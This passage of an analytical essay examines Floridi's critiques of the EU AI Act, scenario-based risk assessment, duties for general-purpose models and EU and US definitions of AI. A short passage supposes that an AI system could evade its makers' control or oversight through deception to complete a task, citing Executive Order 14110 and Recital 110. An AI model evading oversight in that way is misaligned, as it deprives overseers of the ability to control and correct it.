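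In other respects the ban became wider. It now covers distortion the provider did not intend, and the harm no longer has to be physical or psychological. Words such as "appreciably" and "significant" also leave much to the judgement of regulators and courts, so Floridi's worry is smaller but remains.

Floridi found the rules on data too idealistic. The Proposal would have required the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", a standard almost no large database meets. He suggested setting thresholds below which data would be unacceptable. Article 10 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) now requires such data to be error-free and complete "to the best extent possible".

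The final wording is more realistic, but it sets no threshold. Suppose 8 percent of the diagnoses in a set of medical records are wrong, and nobody can correct them. With a limit of 5 percent, a company could not use the records. Under the final wording, it might comply by showing that it had done its best. A threshold would protect patients better here, and companies would know what the law required. But someone would have to choose the number, and an error rate that is harmless in one application may be deadly in another.

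Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in *COMPL-AI Framework* when they tried to turn the Act's requirements into tests for large language models. For instance, the Act calls for "appropriate" explainability without specifying how much is enough, and researchers lack good tools for measuring it.

Floridi disliked the term "human-centric", which the Proposal used for its whole approach. He considered it trivially true, since all technology should serve people, and dangerous, because it suggests that nature exists for human benefit. He still thought the underlying vision was sound, because the Proposal presented AI's potential to help the environment as valuable. The legislators kept the term in Article 1 and listed environmental protection among the things the Act should safeguard. They added few binding environmental duties, although developers of general-purpose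 AI models must document their models' known or estimated energy use.

### Measuring risk by scenario

In *Taking AI risks seriously* (2023), Floridi and four colleagues, including Novelli and Casolari, objected that the Act assigns risk levels to broad fields of application, such as education or employment. They wanted regulators to assess the risk of specific scenarios instead, using a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science.

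In the IPCC's approach, risk depends on four things: the hazard (the possible source of harm), exposure (who or what it could reach), vulnerability (how badly it would harm them) and the response (what people do to limit the harm). Each has its own causes, which Novelli and colleagues call drivers. Drivers can add up, make one another worse, or set off a chain of further effects. Novelli and colleagues criticised the Act for ignoring these interactions.

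Their example is large language models. Suppose a hospital uses one to answer patients' questions about medicines. The hazard is that the model gives a wrong dose, and one driver is a lack of training data on rare drugs. Exposure depends on how many patients use the service. Patients who are very ill or unlikely to question the answer are more vulnerable. If these patients also take the rarest drugs, their vulnerability and the lack of data amplify each other's effects. Having a pharmacist check every answer is a response that lowers the risk. The same model would pose far less risk if the hospital used it to draft job advertisements.

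The successor paper, *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, adds a proportionality test, which weighs the values at stake against one another. The hospital, for example, would have to ask whether the protection patients gain from closing the service justifies restricting their access to information. The researchers suggest using the method to apply the Act, to judge whether a risk is significant, and to help organisations that use AI manage their own risks. The second use would be valuable for the Article 6(3) exemption, which depends on whether a risk is significant.

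The method also helps apply Floridi's earlier distinction between a failure and a harmful use, because an assessor can describe each as a separate scenario. But it makes the law less predictable, because two careful assessors may give the same scenario different scores, whereas a company can look up whether its product is on a list. A new AI system also has no record comparable to the long records of floods and heatwaves that climate scientists use.

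### Rights, costs and the case against the approach

The legal scholar Mantelero (2025) thinks a primarily risk-based approach is a weak foundation for protecting rights, even with more careful measurement. He wanted the law to centre on key principles for AI and to develop a clearer, more coherent way of assessing effects on fundamental rights.

Risk management usually accepts some remaining harm, but a right is supposed to protect each person. If a recruitment tool discriminates against one applicant in ten thousand, a risk manager may call the result acceptable, even though that applicant has still suffered discrimination.

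The final Act partly meets this objection. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), it contains more bans than the Proposal, and EU data protection bodies and civil society groups were important in protecting fundamental rights during the legislative process. The Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. Smuha notes that this duty covers public authorities and companies that assess people's creditworthiness or set insurance prices. Many private employers are therefore exempt, even though recruitment software is high-risk.

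Other critics think the Act demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), published on Verfassungsblog, Vera Lúcia Raposo complains of "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems". She argues that a technical standard meant for healthcare, policing and education will be nearly meaningless in some of them, and that too few independent bodies are qualified to assess conformity. Complicated rules also favour companies with the money and lawyers to handle them. Ebers (2024) also worries about over-regulation, and wants the EU to return to the original risk-based idea and add sector-specific laws.

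Raposo's practical complaints are convincing, but they do not show that the duties are excessive. Training more assessors could solve a shortage. Her point about standards is more serious for the Act's design, because it suggests that systems in the same risk category may need quite different rules. Floridi's distinction between failure and use leads to a similar conclusion.

### Models without a fixed use

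The Proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, so Floridi's 2021 analysis deals with systems that have a particular purpose. His two examples are self-driving cars and facial recognition. A large language model can write a poem, screen job applicants or help a hacker, and its developer may not know which use a customer intends. In *The AI Act and the risks posed by generative AI models*, Elgesem concluded from a later draft that the Act's methods for finding and reducing risks suited many AI systems but not generative models.

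The final Act therefore places duties on the developer of the model, regardless of how customers use it. According to PPC Land's summary, developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

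The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Raposo objects that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses this threshold. That seems a minor problem, since those developers are also the most likely to cross it. A greater weakness is that the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do and indicates little about how people will use it.

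The rules for uses still apply. Guldimann and colleagues explain that if a company builds recruitment software on a general-purpose model, the software is subject to the high-risk rules and the model to its own. Floridi's analysis fits the recruitment software well, but it is less useful for the model, which can fail in one product and be harmfully effective in another.

The Omnibus's new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent shows how the two dangers can combine. It covers systems that providers design for this purpose, a clear case of risk from use. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. An ordinary image generator can therefore be illegal to sell because its safeguards are too weak, so resisting the harmful use depends on making those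 safeguards resilient.

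## Do the European Union and the United States agree on what counts as AI?

The AI Act's bans and risk levels apply only to systems that count as AI under Article 3(1). In his 2023 letter, Floridi argued that the EU and the US already agreed "essentially, even if not entirely" on what counts as AI. He relied mainly on the Proposal for the Act and Executive Order 14110. The EU rewrote the Proposal's definition before adopting the Act, and President Trump revoked the order, although its definition remains in a US statute. The EU and US definitions now differ in wording on the point Floridi cared about most.

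Floridi wanted a legal definition, which only has to state what technology a law covers. A scientific definition would have to give conditions that all AI meets and nothing else does. A legal definition can therefore be useful even if computer scientists dislike it, as long as companies and courts can tell what it covers.

### Six versions of the definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the US and most EU countries, adopted an influential definition of AI in May 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The OECD's blog post *What is AI?* shows each change in wording. The table compares both versions with the Proposal, the order, Floridi's own suggestion and the final Act.

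| Text | What AI is | Its objectives | Its outputs | What it influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Machine-based system | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual environments |
| Proposal, 2021 | Software built with listed techniques | Human-defined | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Environments it interacts with |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Machine-based system | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual environments |
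| OECD, 2023 | Machine-based system | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Physical or virtual environments |
| Floridi, 2023 | Engineered system | Human-defined | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | People and environments |
| Final Article 3(1), 2024 | Machine-based system | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Physical or virtual environments |

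Some definitions add conditions. The final Act and the OECD's 2023 text require a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. Floridi's definition requires it to learn from data and improve its own behaviour.

### Machines, content and environments

Floridi's main point concerns objectives, but he also compares the Proposal and the order on three smaller matters.

The Proposal defined AI as software, so a robot or a fridge counted as AI only because of the programs it ran. The order's "machine-based system" plausibly includes hardware. Floridi feared that the EU's wording would encourage manufacturers to leave smart features out of products such as washing machines to avoid the AI Act, unless customers wanted those features enough to justify the extra cost.

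Any definition of AI gives companies a reason to stay outside it if compliance is expensive, so this worry has little to do with hardware. Floridi recognised that the remedy is to keep the burden light for low-risk products, and the final Act largely does this. The final text also uses the term "machine-based", which the European Commission interprets in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) as covering both hardware and software.

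Floridi found it "astonishing" that the order's definition of AI did not mention content, because debates about copyright, deepfakes and propaganda all concern it. He concluded that, strictly speaking, the order left out much generative AI. But section 3 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), separately defines generative AI as models that imitate their input data to produce synthetic content, including images, video, audio and text. The order also called for guidance on generative AI and ways to label its output.

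Floridi was therefore wrong to suggest that the order overlooked the subject. His strict reading is still arguable, because the order treats generative AI as a class of AI models and its general definition of AI leaves out content. But on that reading, the separate definition of generative AI would apply to almost nothing, which the drafters probably did not intend.

Content is also less distinct from prediction than it looks, because a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The Commission accepts that content can technically be a sequence of predictions or decisions, and says the Act lists it separately because generative AI has made it so common. Nathan Walker makes a similar argument about the American definition in *Lineage Entries*, a collection by Custis, Walker and colleagues. He adds that, of nine executive orders on AI, only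 Biden's defined generative AI. Revoking that order removed the definition, so Floridi's complaint fits federal law better now than when he made it.

The two texts differed only slightly on environments. Floridi understood why American drafters with an interest in cyberwar would mention virtual environments, but he disliked the phrase "real or virtual" because it implies that the virtual is unreal. He preferred "physical or virtual", and thought it would be better still to make no distinction. He also wanted AI's objectives to be socially preferable and ecologically sustainable, which is advice about how people should use AI and doesn't help decide whether a program is AI.

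### Why Floridi wants people in the definition

The Proposal and the order both contained the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Floridi saw this as the core of the consensus. If people set every goal that an AI system pursues, people are responsible when something goes wrong. If a bank's lending system unfairly rejected women, Floridi would look for the people who chose the data, designed the system and decided to use it. He thinks that talk of what AI "wants" is silly at best, and at worst a deliberate distraction from those people.

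Floridi had made a similar argument in June 2021, when he praised the Proposal for refusing to treat AI systems as legal persons. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. If the bank's system had this status, the bank might blame it, and a rejected applicant might win a claim against a system with no money. Floridi held that responsibility rests entirely with the people who design, manufacture, market and use AI.

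He also thought that the consensus counted against warnings that AI may come to dominate humanity. He wrote that existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, "can be left to Hollywood movies". By 2026 he was describing AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can act on its surroundings and complete tasks without understanding anything or having wishes of its own.

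This account supports his view of responsibility better than his dismissal of the risk. A system without wishes can still cause harm that its makers never intended. It could evade their control without understanding what it was doing, if that helped it complete a task.

Regulators took this danger more seriously than Floridi suggested. The same section of the order that contains the definition he admired also describes a class of powerful models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, including models that permit the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Recital 110 of the final AI Act also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Neither text predicts human extinction, so Floridi could still be right about existential risk. But both treat the behaviour of AI systems themselves as a matter for regulators,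 while he had treated it as a subject for science fiction.

### Objectives that nobody wrote down

On 8 November 2023, nine days after Biden signed the order, the OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". Floridi called the change a mistake and suspected the new distinction made no sense. He feared it would encourage stories about AI systems with minds and selfish goals.

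The OECD post distinguishes fairly clearly between explicit and implicit objectives. An objective is explicit if a developer writes it into the system, for example as a score for a game-playing program to maximise. It can also be implicit in rules, as when a driving system has an instruction to stop at red lights but no stated aim of avoiding accidents. With large language models, objectives can be implicit in the training data, and the engineers may not know what they are. Other systems, such as some recommender systems, gradually learn what their users want.

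The OECD's position on responsibility is close to Floridi's. It holds that a system's objectives always trace back to a person who started its development, even though some systems form sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. The OECD deliberately left liability out of the definition. It considers humans ultimately liable and says each country can decide how to assign that liability.

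Experts disagree about the change. In the same collection as Walker, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, shares Floridi's objection. She argues that a system asked to make a sandwich may work out for itself that it has to fetch and cut the bread, but a person still set the goal. She thinks a definition without people gives AI a "mystique" that encourages hype. Custis and Walker reply that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may pursue objectives that no human defined. Walker proposes the wording "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", which would keep people in the definition and still cover the goals that an agent derives from a request.

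Floridi's phrase could even weaken responsibility. If an agent did harm while pursuing a goal that nobody had given it, its maker could argue that the agent had no human-defined objective and so was not AI under the law, which therefore did not apply. The final Act avoids this problem while still placing its duties on companies and public bodies and giving AI systems no legal personality.

The Act also accounts for human choices through a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. The European Commission distinguishes this purpose from the system's objectives. An AI office assistant's objective may be to answer questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. The objectives may come from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment, but the provider chooses the purpose. Since the high-risk rules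 depend largely on that purpose, an authority can hold the provider responsible without first establishing where the objectives came from.

### Where the wording came from

Floridi thinks it plausible that the approach in both the Proposal and the order came, at least indirectly, from an international standard. He cites the standard as ISO/IEC 23894, which covers risk management, but the title and definition he gives are those of ISO/IEC 22989, which covers AI concepts and terminology.

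The wrong number does not affect his argument, but the American text is closer to the OECD's 2019 definition than to the standard. The order's terms "machine-based system", "predictions" and "real or virtual environments" all appear in the OECD definition, while the standard defines an "engineered system" that generates "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions". The order's second sentence, about perceiving environments and turning those perceptions into models, also closely follows the fuller OECD text that Floridi prints in his letter.

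Floridi notes that the order took its definition from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and Walker explains that Congress based that definition on the OECD's. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most definitions in regulations and standards derive from the OECD's work.

The 2020 law may lack the word "content" simply because it drew on the OECD's definition, which had left the word out more than three years before the launch of ChatGPT. Floridi suggested that the law omitted it because of its focus on defence and security, but the OECD has no military role.

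The standard is a more plausible source for the Proposal, since both put content first in their lists of outputs. Drafts of the standard had been circulating since 2018, so Commission officials could have borrowed from them. The resemblance does not prove that they did, and Sun and colleagues trace the Proposal to the OECD as well.

The OECD connection also raises a problem for Floridi's reading of "human-defined objectives". He says that in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, people use the objectives to judge a system's performance from outside, which leaves open the possibility that AI will outperform people. In the two legal texts, he thinks, the objectives guide and constrain the system itself. Yet Sun and colleagues found that the OECD based its 2019 framework on an earlier edition of the same textbook. Legislators can give borrowed words a new meaning, but Floridi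 offers no evidence that they did.

### Testing the definitions on three systems

Floridi ends his letter with his own definition of AI. He added learning because he thinks it distinguishes new forms of AI from other artefacts, and he added people because the other definitions mentioned only environments. He joins the conditions with "and", so a system has to meet them all. The table applies his definition and Article 3(1) to three systems.

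| System | Floridi's definition | Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system that diagnoses patients using rules from doctors | Not AI, because it does not learn from data | Probably AI if it reasons from the rules, but not if it only executes them |
| Spam filter that stays fixed after training | AI only if improvement during training counts | AI |
| Chatbot whose language model stays fixed after training | AI only if improvement during training counts | AI |

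Developers usually train a model before release and then leave its parameters unchanged. If this training counts as the system improving its own behaviour, the spam filter and the chatbot meet Floridi's definition. If the system has to keep improving after release, neither meets it, which he is unlikely to have intended. Article 3(1) avoids the problem because it says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment. The European Commission confirms that a system does not have to adapt, and gives a trained spam filter as an example of AI.

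The expert system fails Floridi's test on either reading. This is odd, because the Proposal's list of techniques included logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and he had called the list "necessarily and sufficiently inclusive". The exclusion could also matter in practice, because a lending system that applies badly chosen rules can discriminate just as a trained model can.

The Commission is also not entirely clear about whether expert systems count as AI. In its guidelines, it counts early medical expert systems as AI but later mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

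The European Union and the United States could adopt the same definition of AI and still disagree about which systems it covers, because even near-identical wording can be interpreted differently. The OECD's post discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an example of AI that reasons from knowledge supplied by humans. But the Commission says that a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions using predefined rules falls outside Article 3(1).

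In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, which he revised after the Proposal appeared, Schuett (2019) concluded that lawmakers should not use the term AI to set the scope of a law. He found existing definitions too vague and far too broad, since they include harmless systems such as game-playing programs. He suggested regulating particular techniques, uses and capabilities instead. The AI Act partly follows this advice by attaching most duties to particular uses. But a company with a simple recruitment tool still has to decide whether the tool is AI before it knows whether the high-risk rules apply.

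### The wording in use now

The final Act includes hardware and content, as Floridi wanted, but not human-defined objectives. He had hoped the negotiators would follow the Council's draft, which referred simply to "objectives", but they chose the Parliament's "explicit or implicit objectives". They also required a system to infer how to generate outputs, although Floridi had criticised similar wording in the Council's draft as "poorly written, confusing, and conceptually wrong".

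*Recital 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, shows that the EU wanted its definition to match international work closely. Sun and colleagues report that the OECD in turn revised its text, partly to align with laws the EU was preparing. The closest match is therefore between the EU's definition and the OECD's.

US federal law still has the older phrase in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), the statute that Biden's order relied on (GovInfo). In January 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14179, telling officials to review everything done under Biden's revoked order (Federal Register (2025)), but he kept the same statutory definition (Counsel Stack). Walker counts six executive orders by the two presidents that used it between 2023 and 2025.

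The EU and the US disagree less than it seems from the wording of their definitions. The US belongs to the OECD, whose members agreed on the 2023 revision, so it accepted "explicit or implicit objectives" internationally while keeping "human-defined objectives" at home. The general definition also mattered less under Biden's order than Article 3(1) does under the AI Act, because the order's main reporting duty for developers depended on a separate definition of powerful models and, initially, on the amount of computation used in training.

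American law is not uniform either. Colorado's AI Act, which the state passed in 2024 and then postponed, refers to "any explicit or implicit objective", so its wording is closer to the EU's than to the federal statute's. Walker also found that a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office still cites an older definition from a defence law. That definition, which Schuett quotes, includes systems "designed to think or act like a human", wording of the kind Floridi believed the federal government had dropped.
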